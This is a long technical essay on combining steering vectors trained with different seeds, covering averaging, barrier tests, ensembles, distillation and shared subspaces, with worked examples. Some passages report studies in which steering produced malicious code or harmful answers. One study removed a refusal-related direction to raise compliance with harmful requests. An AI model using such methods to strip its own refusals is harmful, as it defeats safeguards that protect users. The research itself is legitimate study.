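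Strong steering visibly changes how a model responds. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that a high α can make the output incoherent. In the one-shot experiments on harmful code, moderate strengths produced generally malicious answers, and high strengths produced code and talk of hacking even when the question was unrelated to computers.

A switch like this can happen even if the logits are linear, because a logit that starts low and rises steeply will eventually overtake one that rises slowly. A more direct check is to record the logits under each vector and under the average vector, on the same fixed text. If the average vector's logits differ from the mean of the individual vectors' logits by much less than the size of the steering effect, the proof nearly applies at that strength.

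### A barrier test for steering vectors

The definition of Frankle and colleagues works for steering vectors with the loss in place of the error rate. For two runs i and j, the points on the line are v(t) = (1 − t)vᵢ + tvⱼ, and the barrier is

B = max L(v(t)) − ½[L(vᵢ) + L(vⱼ)], for t between 0 and 1

1. Align the vectors' signs and multiply each by its own strength, as for averaging.

2. Choose prompts and target texts that no run trained on, and use the same ones at every point.

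3. Compute the loss at t = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and calculate B.

4. Repeat with each v(t) rescaled to the length (1 − t)‖vᵢ‖ + t‖vⱼ‖, so that the length no longer dips in the middle.

5. Let the model write freely at the two ends, the midpoint and any point with an unusual loss, and score both the behaviour and the fluency. The accuracy drops that Hepburn and colleagues found behind small loss barriers are the reason for this step.

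The fourth step distinguishes lost strength from a real barrier. An example uses the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3), two invented models, and a loss equal to the squared difference between a model's output and 1. In the first model, the output is the amount by which the vector's length exceeds 2. In the second, the output is the sum of the amounts by which individual entries exceed 2. Both vectors have zero loss in both models.

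| Invented model | Barrier on the plain line | Barrier with length held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for the length | 0.77 | 0 |
| A separate threshold for each entry | 1.00 | 0.58 |

In the first model, a larger α fully repairs the average. In the second, rescaling helps but the average still falls well short, so the developer should keep the runs separate or look for others that combine better. Commenters considered both explanations for the "write code" vectors, and this test could have distinguished them. If two vectors point in almost opposite directions, the line between them passes close to zero and the rescaled points become unstable, so the developer should recheck the signs first.

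When the two ends have very different losses, B can be large even if there is no hump between them. For example, if the loss rises linearly from 0.4 to 1.0, the highest loss is 1.0 and the average of the ends is 0.7, so B = 0.3. Mrabah and colleagues avoid this by measuring the rise above the straight line between the two end losses, which gives zero here.

It also helps to divide the barrier by the improvement from steering. If the unsteered model has a loss of 2.5 and both runs have 0.5, a barrier of 0.1 is 5% of the improvement, and a barrier of 2.0 means that some mixture does no better than the unsteered model.

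Five runs make ten pairs. With nine interior points per pair and two versions of each line, the test takes 180 loss evaluations, plus five for the runs themselves. A first pass over only the midpoints takes 20.

### From pairs to the whole set

The average of all the runs can fail even if every pair passes, because it doesn't lie on any of the lines between pairs that the test covers. Suppose a behaviour appears only when at least one entry of the vector exceeds 2, and three runs produce the vectors (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). If points on the line between any two of them are rescaled to length 3, their largest entry is always at least 2.12, so every pair passes. The average of all three, rescaled to the same length, is (1.73, 1.73, 1.73), which has no entry above 2, so the behaviour doesn't appear.

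In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found multi-dimensional regions of low loss in weight space that connect many independently trained networks. The plain average of a given set of runs may still lie outside these regions, so it needs its own test.

The absence of a barrier also doesn't guarantee that averaging improves on the individual runs. If the loss is flat along the line between runs, their average is about as good as they are. The average is better only if the loss is lower in the middle. An average that only matches the mean run may still be useful if it protects against drawing a bad one.

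### Greedy selection with five runs

The greedy recipe covers both pairs and larger groups because it scores the actual average at every step. Before scoring each trial average of steering vectors, a developer needs to rescale it, search for α and check fluency, as usual. The fluency check could follow *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, which considers only settings with an average coherence score of at least 75 and picks the one that best expresses the desired trait.

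The numbers below are invented to illustrate the procedure. Each is a success rate on 200 validation prompts.

| Run considered | Its own score | Average tried | Score of the average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | A alone | 74% | Start |
| B | 72% | A, B | 77% | Keep |
| C | 71% | A, B, C | 75% | Drop |
| D | 66% | A, B, D | 78.5% | Keep |
| E | 41% | A, B, D, E | 70% | Drop |

The final vector is the average of A, B and D. Run C scores higher than D on its own, but adding it lowers the averaged vector's score, perhaps because there is a barrier between C and one of the other runs. The order in which runs are tried matters too, since C might have been included if D had been tried first. In the soup experiments, random orders lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about a quarter of a point, but there were 72 models to choose from.

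By construction, the selected average cannot score below the best single run on the validation prompts, but it easily can on new prompts. The final score of 78.5% is probably too high because it is the highest of nine (five single runs and four averages). If all nine vectors were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.9 points, the highest score would be 2.8 points too high on average. Choosing among five values of α for each vector would give 45 scores and raise the expected overestimate to about 4.2 points. The overestimate would be smaller in practice because real scores share prompts and vectors, so their errors are not fully independent. Still, the 4.5-point lead over run A amounts to only nine prompts.

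Wortsman and colleagues had much less of this problem. They set aside about 25,000 ImageNet training images (2%) for validation, which gives a standard error of about 0.25 points at 80% accuracy. With 200 prompts, the standard error at that accuracy is about 3 points. A developer with so few prompts could accept a run only if it improves the average's score by a margin set in advance, or could skip selection and average every run that passes a basic check. Either way, the developer would need to compare the final average with run A on a fresh set of test prompts.

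### Averaging checkpoints of one run

A cheaper option is to average several late checkpoints (saved copies of the vector) from a single run, as in stochastic weight averaging. This removes a different kind of variation. Write the vector from run i at a late step t as

vᵢₜ = μ + εᵢ + ξᵢₜ

where εᵢ is the part of the deviation that stays with the run, and ξᵢₜ is the movement from step to step. Averaging checkpoints shrinks only ξ. Suppose the mean squared length is 16 for ε and 9 for ξ, and all the deviations are independent. A single vector then has a mean squared deviation of 25. Averaging ten checkpoints of one run reduces it to 16.9, while averaging the final vectors of ten runs reduces it to 2.5. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble one another, so the real benefit of the first method would be smaller still.

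Averaging checkpoints is most useful when the vector is still changing at the end of training. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) describes averaging as a way to reduce noise, and says it may also replace lowering the learning rate. Averaging therefore helps less when the learning rate has already fallen close to zero.

The two methods can be combined by averaging a few late checkpoints within each run and then averaging across runs. Wortsman and colleagues did something similar with their largest image model, keeping a running average of the weights in every run. Heavy averaging within runs generally gave the best single models, but the greedy soup had higher validation accuracy when its ingredients were only lightly averaged. The amount of averaging within runs should therefore be chosen by the score of the final combination.

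## Combining the outputs of several steered models

An output ensemble keeps the learned vectors separate, so none of them loses length. A loss barrier between two vectors does no harm either, because the model never runs at a point between them. However, the ensemble needs extra computation for every token.

### Writing one reply with several vectors

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, set out the usual procedure for combining language models. With k steering vectors and one frozen model, it becomes:

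1. Run the model on the prompt and the reply so far, once with each vector at its own strength. This gives k next-token distributions.
2. Combine them into one distribution.
3. Sample one token from it.
4. Add that token to the reply under every vector, and repeat until the reply ends.

All the runs continue the same text. If one vector steers toward Python and another toward JavaScript, the first few tokens usually determine the language, and both runs then predict the next tokens from that shared beginning.

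Two rules are common for step 2. The first averages the probabilities. The second averages the logits and then converts them to probabilities, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it to sum to 1. In a third method, voting, the model writes a complete answer with each vector, and the most frequent answer is used, so nothing is combined token by token.

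Suppose the reply is a single word, Yes or No, and Yes is the desired behaviour. Two vectors each give Yes a probability of 80%, and a third gives it 1%.

| Rule | Calculation | Probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.01)/3 | 54% |
| Average the logits | Mean log-odds (1.39 + 1.39 − 4.60)/3 = −0.61 | 35% |
| Vote on three sampled answers | 0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.01 | 64% |

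Averaging logits lets the third vector nearly rule out a token on its own. *When to Ensemble* (2025), which combines models only at selected tokens, uses the geometric mean because it strongly penalises any token that has a low probability under one model.

Averaging logits can make a token unlikely if even one run gives it a very low probability. This hurts when one run has failed to learn the behaviour, but it helps when a bad vector makes the model write nonsense. Suppose one of five vectors puts 10% of its probability on a wrong token at every step, and the other four give that token 0.01%. Averaging probabilities gives the token about 2%, so a reply of 100 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one such error. Averaging logits gives it about 0.04%, which reduces the chance to 4%, provided the runs otherwise agree.

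Voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't work for a vector that changes tone or style, because the replies will all be worded differently.

### One random vector per reply

Picking one of the vectors at random for each reply takes less computation. Suppose five vectors have success rates of 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 30%. A reply then has a 70% chance of success, the same as a developer could expect from training a single vector and using it. Random choice keeps the worst vector from being used for every reply, so the success rate over thousands of replies will be close to 70%, but the outcome of any single reply is as uncertain as before.

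*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that if each complete text comes from one randomly chosen ensemble member, the expected accuracy is the weighted average of the members' accuracies, so it cannot exceed the best member's.

If the developer instead picks a new vector at random for each token, Fu and colleagues prove that the probability of token y is (1/k)Σpᵢ(y), the same as averaging the k models' probabilities. This equivalence requires sampling, so it fails for greedy decoding, and it doesn't apply to averaged logits.

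Combining outputs at every token can beat the best member when the vectors are good at different parts of a task. For example, a task might have two steps, each with one right and one wrong token. The first vector is right 90% of the time on step 1 and 50% on step 2, while the second is right 50% of the time on step 1 and 90% on step 2.

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
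| First vector alone | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Second vector alone | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Random vector for each reply | 70% | 70% | 45% |
| Averaged probabilities, or random vector for each token | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Averaged logits | 75% | 75% | 56% |

With one random vector per reply, the two steps are no longer independent, which is why the third row gives 45% and not 49%.

### How an ensemble relates to the vector average

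For small differences between the vectors, averaging the logits gives the same result as steering with the mean vector. Let dᵢ = vᵢ − v̄ be the difference between vector i and the mean, and expand the logit of any one token around the mean:

o(x, αvᵢ) ≈ o(x, αv̄) + αJdᵢ + ½α²dᵢᵀHdᵢ

J and H are the slope and the curvature at the point αv̄. The differences dᵢ sum to zero, so averaging over the k vectors removes the linear term and leaves

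(1/k)Σo(x, αvᵢ) − o(x, αv̄) ≈ (α²/2k)Σdᵢᵀ H dᵢ

The left side is the gap between the ensemble and the vector average, and with k = 2 it reduces to the earlier formula for two vectors. The gap is zero if the logits don't curve between the vectors, even if they curve sharply between the unsteered model and the steered one. Otherwise its size depends on how spread out the vectors are. For vectors of length a with an average cosine similarity of ρ, the mean squared length of dᵢ is a²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k. With five runs this is 0.08a² at ρ = 0.9 and 0.56a² at ρ = 0.3, so for equal curvature the gap is seven times as large at ρ = 0.3.

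Averaging the steered models' probabilities also matches steering with the average vector to first order. But softmax is nonlinear, so the two can differ even when the logits are linear in the steering vector.

Under strong steering, the logits are not linear in the steering strength α. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied difference-in-means vectors and proved that as α grows, a transformer's logits approach fixed values that depend on the vector and not on the prompt. This happens because the final normalisation step rescales the activation, whatever its length. In tests on language models, the loss on ordinary text levelled off at high strengths, as the proof implies. They also found that the probability of most tokens related to the target concept rises with α and then falls. This pattern also appears in their simplified model,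 where the logits are linear in α, so it is not by itself evidence of nonlinear logits.

### When the ensemble works and the average fails

The earlier guarantee for the vector average required linear outputs and a convex loss, but an ensemble requires only the convex loss. With the ordinary language-modelling loss, the averaged logits therefore have a loss no higher than the mean loss of the runs, even if the loss is high at points between their vectors. The same bound holds for averaged probabilities, because −log p is convex in p. As before, the bounds apply only to fixed text and don't guarantee an improvement over the best run.

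An ensemble is therefore worth trying when each vector works alone but their average still fails after rescaling and a new search for α. In the earlier hypothetical example with three perpendicular vectors, the rescaled average lost the behaviour, but an ensemble would combine three predictions that each show it. The "write code" vectors may be a real example, although rescaling also worked there and took less compute.

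### Evidence from other ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) used ensembles, already an established way to improve neural networks' accuracy, to measure uncertainty. The method trains several networks from different random starting values and averages their predicted probabilities. For steering, this suggests recording how much the runs disagree on each prompt, since a large disagreement would indicate that control on that prompt depends on the seed.

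Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used a method closer to steering vectors. They trained soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the input of a frozen model, and pointed out that several prompts can share one model in an efficient "prompt ensemble".

More recent results on averaging probabilities are mixed. Fu and colleagues combined two small Qwen models that scored 79.8% and 79.4% on school mathematics problems, and the ensemble scored 83.1%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the same ensemble scored 66.1%, slightly below the better model's 66.8%. These figures somewhat favour the ensemble because they use the best weights found in a search. Adding a third model to another pair gave little or no further gain.

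Chan and colleagues found that averaging probabilities was usually worse than using rules that favour agreement. Their tests with one model and two prompts are the closest to steering, since the model's weights are the same in both runs. They combined the probabilities of whole texts rather than single tokens. Calculating the combined probabilities exactly is infeasible, so they used sequential Monte Carlo, which generates ten replies in parallel, repeatedly scores the unfinished texts under the combining rule, and replaces low-scoring texts with copies of high-scoring ones. The table gives some of the accuracies.

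| Task and model | Better prompt alone | Mean probability | Geometric mean | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting, Llama | 37.1% | 37.5% | 41.2% | 43.2% |
| Database queries, Llama | 36.9% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| School mathematics, Phi | 15.4% | 3.9% | 33.1% | 28.4% |
| School mathematics, Qwen | 84.8% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 79.1% |
| MMLU, Llama | 58.3% | 49.7% | 54.5% | 57.2% |

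The last two rows show the risk of including a weak member in an ensemble. Qwen's other prompt scored only 66.8% on mathematics and Llama's other prompt 45.5% on MMLU, and no combination rule did as well as using the better prompt alone. A developer should therefore remove clearly failed runs before combining the rest.

The simpler token-by-token procedure may give smaller gains. For Phi on word sorting, the geometric mean scored 28.5% with sequential Monte Carlo but 26.2% token by token, the same as the better prompt alone. A small GPT-2 experiment by Chan and colleagues, which combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", suggests a reason. The token-by-token rule gave too little weight to "Carl Sagan" and too much to bland endings such as "a great guy", because their first words are likely after both prompts. Averaging the logits of steered runs could make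 the text blander in the same way.

In the closest test that uses steering, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed one vector for step-by-step reasoning and took a majority vote over answers generated at 20 steering strengths (*Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*). Compared with a vote over the same number of unsteered answers, mean accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science questions rose from 52.6% to 56.0% for a Llama model and from 67.8% to 71.6% for a Qwen model. All the steered answers used the same vector, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether voting reduces differences between seeds. The gain might also come from steering itself rather than from varying the strength. A vote over 20 answers at one good strength would help separate these explanations.

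Seed ensembles need a similar control, because voting helps even with a single model. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that a majority vote over repeated answers beat several more complicated ways of using extra computation. A vote across five vectors should therefore be compared with a vote over five answers from the best single vector. If five answers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time, but if all five vectors succeed on the same 70% of prompts and fail on the rest, the vote is also right only 70% of the time.

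An ensemble can also make results more repeatable without improving them. Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026), in *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, averaged several models' ratings of restaurant reviews. They proved that one restaurant's lead over another in the averaged ratings is the mean of the models' leads, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. But the variance of that lead from repeated sampling is the models' average variance divided by the number of models. If steered models give numerical ratings, the same algebra applies to independent differences between training seeds. It doesn't apply exactly to success rates on generated text, because the ensemble's success rate is not the average of the individual runs' success rates.

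### Computation and memory

An ensemble of k vectors needs up to k passes through the model per token. Fu and colleagues measured 63.7 tokens per second for a single model and 32.7 for a two-model ensemble. Putting the two models on separate processors raised the ensemble's speed only to 34.6, because the models had to exchange data at every token. Picking one model at random for each token gave 58.3 tokens per second.

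Unlike an ensemble of different models, an ensemble of steered copies of one model needs only one set of weights in memory, and the processor can handle the k runs as a batch with a different vector for each. If every vector is added at the same single layer, the layers before it compute the same activations in all the runs and need to run only once. For five vectors added halfway through a 32-layer model, each token takes 16 + 5 × 16 = 96 layer computations, which is three times as many as a single run instead of five times. If the vectors are added at nearly every layer, the runs can share almost no computation.

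The attention cache accounts for most of the growth in memory. It stores keys and values for earlier tokens so that the model needn't recompute them. Steering changes these keys and values in all later layers, so each vector needs its own cache for those layers. In a 32-layer model that stores 2,048 numbers per layer and token, at two bytes each, a text of 4,000 tokens takes about 0.5 GB of cache for one run and 2.6 GB for five. Sharing the cache for the first 16 layers reduces the total for five runs to 1.6 GB.

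Choosing a steering vector at random for each token still requires keeping a cache for every vector. If a vector has not been used for several tokens, its cache is missing the entries for those tokens. Fu and colleagues fill them in with a single pass when the vector is next chosen, which takes about as long as generating one token.

### Distilling the ensemble into one vector

A developer could avoid these running costs by training one new vector, u, to imitate the ensemble. This is a proposal, although the training loop is the usual one for learned vectors, which *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used to make a model reproduce a given sentence. Here the target would be the ensemble's combined next-token distribution p̄ instead of a sentence. The loss to minimise is

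D(u) = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_y p̄ₜ(y) log[p̄ₜ(y)/p_u,ₜ(y)]

where p_u,ₜ is the distribution at token t of the model steered with u. D is zero only if the two distributions match at every token.

1. Let the ensemble write replies to a set of training prompts, and save p̄ₜ at every token.
2. Start u at the vector average, with its length and strength already tuned.
3. Run the frozen model with u on the saved text, and reduce D by gradient descent on u alone.
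4. Compare u with the vector average, the best single run and the full ensemble on new prompts.

D at step 2 measures how far the vector average is from the ensemble. If the ensemble averages logits and the logits are linear in the vector, the unscaled average already gives D = 0, so distillation cannot improve on it. Distillation is useful only when some other single vector matches the ensemble more closely than the average does.

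Such a vector may not exist. Chen and colleagues recovered a steering vector from full distributions, but a single vector had produced those distributions, so a perfect solution existed. An ensemble might succeed on one prompt because of its first member and on another because of its second, and one fixed vector may be unable to do both. D would then stay well above zero however long the training lasted, and the developer would have to either run the ensemble, with its extra computation, or accept a weaker vector.

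## Extracting a subspace that the runs share

A shared subspace is a compromise between a single vector and an ensemble. The developer keeps the few directions that the runs have most in common and steers only within them. Researchers have extracted subspaces from autoencoders trained with different seeds and from steering vectors computed on different examples. Applying the same mathematics to steering vectors retrained with new seeds is still a proposal.

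### The procedure

1. Collect n vectors under the same conditions as for averaging. If every run started from the same nonzero vector, subtract it, or the SVD may pick out the starting vector as a shared direction.

2. Scale every vector to length 1. The next steps work with squares, so a vector of length 3 would otherwise count nine times as much as one of length 1.

3. Stack the vectors as the rows of a table with n rows and d columns. Do not subtract their mean first, as principal component analysis does, because the mean contains much of what the runs share.

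4. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the table. It finds the direction b₁ for which the squared cosines with the n vectors have the largest sum, then the best direction b₂ perpendicular to b₁, and so on. Each sum is a squared singular value. Together they add up to n, so dividing by n gives each direction's share of the total.

5. Compare these values with those of n random unit vectors, which lie roughly between (1 − √(n/d))² and (1 + √(n/d))². For five vectors with 4,096 entries, the range is 0.93 to 1.07, so a first direction with much more than 21% of the total is unlikely to be chance.

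6. Choose the rank k, the number of directions to keep, and check the result on runs that the SVD did not include.

### Reading the singular values

If every pair among n unit vectors has the same cosine similarity ρ ≥ 0, the first squared singular value is 1 + (n − 1)ρ and each of the others is 1 − ρ. For five vectors with ρ = 0.3, the first value is 2.2 and the other four are 0.7, so the first direction holds 2.2/5 = 44% of the total and each of the others holds 14%.

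| Five unit vectors | Squared singular values | Shares of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100%, then nothing |
| All pairs at cosine 0.3 | 2.2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 44%, then 14% each |
| Evenly spread within one plane | 2.5, 2.5, 0, 0, 0 | 50% each, then nothing |
| Perpendicular | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% each |

Perpendicular vectors have no smaller shared subspace, because dropping any direction loses a fifth of the total. Jacob G-W's "write code" vectors would look like this at the layer where he added them. When the vectors lie in one plane, two directions describe them completely, but the choice of axes within the plane is arbitrary. A developer who kept only one direction would lose half the total, and a small change in the runs could rotate that direction within the plane.

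### Checking on new runs

The 44% is too optimistic as a measure of what the runs share, because the SVD fitted the first direction to these particular five vectors. Suppose a sixth run also has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with each of them. The share of its squared length that lies along b₁ is

nρ²/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 0.45/2.2 = 20%

The other four directions hold 56% of the original total but none of the new vector, because they describe only how the five runs differ from one another, and the sixth run is equally similar to all five. The right rank in this example is therefore 1. The first direction's 20% share of the new vector is still far above chance, since an arbitrary direction in 4,096 dimensions would hold about 0.02% of a random vector.

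With only a few runs, the developer can leave out each one in turn, extract the subspace from the rest and measure how much of the omitted vector lies in that subspace. In the example, that share would average 19%. A second direction is worth keeping only if it clearly raises this average.

Another check is to split the runs into two halves and extract k directions from each. The singular values of the k × k table of dot products between the two sets are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. A value of 1 means that the subspaces share a direction. Cai and colleagues average these cosines to compare the 20 main directions of a model's activations before and after steering. For ten runs with ρ = 0.3, the first directions of the two halves would have a cosine of 0.68, compared with 0.3 for two single runs.

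### Sign flips and the difference from the mean

The SVD works with squared cosines, so replacing any run's vector v with −v changes none of the singular values or directions. This helps when the training method doesn't fix the sign, since the vectors would then partly cancel in a plain average. The sign of b₁ is also arbitrary, so software may return either b₁ or −b₁.

If the signs match and all pairs are equally similar, b₁ points along the mean, so with k = 1 the SVD gives the same direction as averaging. If the similarities are unequal, b₁ leans towards the largest group of similar runs. For the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), b₁ is (1, 0), with no contribution from the third run, while the mean is (2/3, 1/3).

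Ignoring signs can also do harm when training has already fixed them. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the output changes by 2v₁ + v₂, so the vectors (4, −4) and (0, 4) both change it by 4. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, their first singular direction is (0.38, −0.92), which accounts for 85% of their total squared length but changes the output by only 0.16 in absolute value. The normalised mean, scaled to length 1, is (0.92, 0.38) and changes the output by 2.23, close to the maximum for a vector of length 1.

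The vectors from the two runs differ mainly in a component that has opposite signs and no effect on the output. The SVD counts these opposite components as agreement, so a developer should compare b₁ with the mean. In this example they are perpendicular, which is a clear warning when the training loss fixes the sign.

### What varies in the published evidence

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on seeds in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the initialisation. Each autoencoder learned 16,384 features, each with a direction in the 768-dimensional activation space. A feature counted as recurring in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About half the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs,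 and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

The unstable features of different runs nevertheless spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions of one run's unstable features and measured how much of another run's unstable features they captured. They captured about as much as the other run's own main directions did.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic test to show how this can happen. They built data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. New autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but a learned feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The runs found similar planes but divided them into features differently, as in the third row of the table of singular values. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real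 model arises this way.

The subspace in GPT-2 was also large. Its effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to minor ones, was 59% to 65% of the maximum, or about 450 to 500 dimensions. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain about 59% of a typical vector's squared length. The study therefore supports the idea that different seeds can produce different directions within a shared subspace, but it does not support the idea that two or three directions are enough for steering.

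Gerasimov and colleagues also combined the runs. They pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, built a new autoencoder from the features that recurred most often and trained it briefly. The new autoencoder had fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well. Each steering run produces one vector rather than thousands, so there are far fewer to select from.

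Studies of fine-tuned models usually compare models that differ in more than the seed. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the weights of many networks with the same architecture lie near a shared low-rank subspace. The evidence includes about 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 image models and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B. The full models differed in training data as well as initialisation, so the result doesn't show how much similarity to expect when only the seed changes.

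Cai and colleagues tested learned steering vectors, but they varied the training setup. They trained a set of vectors, one per layer, to imitate their improved model, then a second set perpendicular to the first, a third perpendicular to both, and so on. On science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with the first set alone and 62.0% with the eighth alone. Independent runs could therefore find perpendicular vectors that work almost equally well.

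Even so, training seems more likely to reach some of these solutions than others. When Cai and colleagues repeated the process with differently trained teacher models, the original first set was more similar to the new first set than to the later ones, and the same held for the second set and so on. Vectors trained on the student's own text also aligned with those trained on the teacher's. If the same tendency holds across seeds, the first singular value of a set of runs should be clearly larger than the rest.

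### Low-rank structure across prompts

One vector spans a single dimension, so a claim that steering is "low-rank" must refer to a collection of vectors. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, the collection contains, for each prompt, the difference in activations between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original model. The researchers combined different numbers of main directions into the steering vector and counted how many of 313 harmful requests received a coherent harmful answer.

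| Directions combined | Coherent harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 8.6% |
| 10 | 13.4% |
| 15 | 13.1% |

The researchers conclude that the steering vectors are approximately low-rank, since the effect levels off at ten directions out of 5,120. But those ten directions reproduce only about 40% to 60% of the effect of the full mean-difference vector, which produced harmful answers to 23% of the requests in the main experiment and 34% in a comparison of layers.

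The gap may arise because the researchers subtracted the mean before the SVD, so the directions describe how prompts differ from the average and not what they share. Centring the five vectors with ρ = 0.3 in the same way would remove the shared direction completely and leave four equal values of 0.7. That the first direction failed on its own is therefore not evidence against using b₁ from an uncentred SVD. The differences also come from prompts processed by one fine-tuned model, so they don't show how seeds differ.

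### Splitting a vector into several concepts

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) combine examples to find the components of a difference-in-means vector. They match each activation from texts that have the target property to its nearest neighbour among activations from other texts, then subtract one from the other to get a large set of small steering vectors. A sparse autoencoder with only 16 features learns directions that it can combine to rebuild these vectors. Language models then describe how each direction affects the output and discard any that are unclear, irrelevant or redundant.

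Two to seven directions remained in each test, across two models, two layers and two datasets. For example, a vector computed from unsafe answers split into directions for hacking, explosives and human trafficking, but also directions for calling a request illegal.

Replacing the autoencoder with an SVD gave directions with about equally consistent effects but different meanings. Hiramatsu and colleagues took the top 16 singular directions and tried both signs of each, since the SVD does not determine the sign. For unsafe answers at a later layer of Llama, the only SVD direction kept made the model use the word "online", while the autoencoder's directions concerned disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives. Increasing the number of directions from 16 to 128 in one Qwen layer raised the number of usable ones from 7 to 33 with the autoencoder but only from 7 to 11 with the SVD.

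They also repeated the whole procedure with a second seed. The concepts were broadly similar but not identical, and the number of surviving directions changed in six of the eight cases, for example from four to six or from seven to five. The concepts were compared using written descriptions of the directions. Measuring the principal angles between the two sets would show whether the subspace had changed or only the directions chosen within it.

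### Removing and adding

To remove a subspace from an activation, subtract the activation's component along each direction:

h′ = h − (b₁·h)b₁ − … − (b_k·h)b_k

For h = (2, −1, 0.5) and a single direction b = (0.6, 0, −0.8), the dot product is 0.8, and removing b from h gives (1.52, −1, 1.14), which has no component along b. Replacing b with −b gives the same result, and the dot product determines how much to subtract, so removal doesn't require choosing a sign or a strength. Removal is not the reverse of steering, because if the unsteered model barely uses these directions, removing them may change little even though adding a vector along them has a large effect.

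The same formula can remove an unwanted part of a steering vector. Hiramatsu and colleagues removed the refusal-related direction from the "unsafe" vector and measured compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. At the earlier Qwen layer, the score rose from 0.057 with the original vector to 0.352. With a second seed, it rose from 0.096 to 0.373, so the result did not depend on a single autoencoder. Removing a direction found by SVD instead raised the score only to 0.107. At the later layers of both models, the autoencoder's directions made little difference.

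Adding along a subspace requires coordinates c₁ … c_k, which define the vector

v = c₁b₁ + … + c_kb_k

The simplest choice is to project the average v̄ of the runs onto the subspace, so that cⱼ = bⱼ·v̄. Flipping a direction's sign also flips its coordinate, so v stays the same. Keeping all n directions returns the average unchanged, because the average lies in the space that the runs span. Keeping fewer removes the part of the average that lies outside the subspace, so the developer needs to search for α again. If the signs of the original vectors are unknown, v̄ is unreliable, and the developer should test both b₁ and −b₁ on validation prompts.

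The alternative is to refit the coordinates by gradient descent, starting from the average vector's coordinates. With k = 3, training adjusts three numbers instead of 4,096. The gradient for cⱼ is bⱼ·g, where g is the usual gradient for the whole vector. A few examples may be enough to fit them. If every update uses all the examples and the starting point is fixed, the refit adds almost no randomness. The subspace still depends on the runs that produced it, so a fair test would extract one subspace from each of two separate groups of runs and compare the refitted vectors.

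A subspace also contains directions that no run produced. Cai and colleagues cite work suggesting that a multi-dimensional "concept cone" controls refusal. A cone includes only combinations with non-negative weights, so an arbitrary point in the subspace containing it may not steer as intended.

### Unrelated features in a larger subspace

Adding more directions to the subspace raises the chance of including an irrelevant one. When Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the SVD to differences between medical and general texts, some of the directions they kept for Llama made the model discuss climate change or neural networks. Removing a subspace that contains such directions could damage unrelated abilities, and refitting within it gives training more ways to overfit a small dataset.

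Testing on new seeds can expose directions specific to individual runs, but not irrelevant features that every run learned from the same data. To find those features, the developer has to steer with each direction separately and read the outputs, then check that removing the subspace leaves performance on ordinary tasks unchanged. The safest choice is the smallest rank that controls the behaviour about as well as larger ranks do.

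Taking the subspace from the model's activations instead of from the steering vectors carries a different risk, which is that projection may remove most of a learned vector. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) projects steering vectors onto the main directions of activations from 500 prompts. It tries ranks from 4 to 256 and weighs trait strength against text coherence. But Cai and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of the squared length of their learned vectors lay in the top 10% of activation directions, compared with 10% for random vectors. Projecting such a vector onto those directions would leave it with 10% to 14% of its length. When they restricted the vectors to the top 30% of directions during training, the model did not recover the usual gain.

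### When the runs agree only in a later layer

Steering vectors from different runs can share no subspace at the layer where they are applied and still produce activations that share one at a later layer. For instance, twenty perpendicular "write code" vectors at layer 8 would be spread evenly over twenty directions, with 5% in each, even though different coding vectors led to very similar activations at layer 16.

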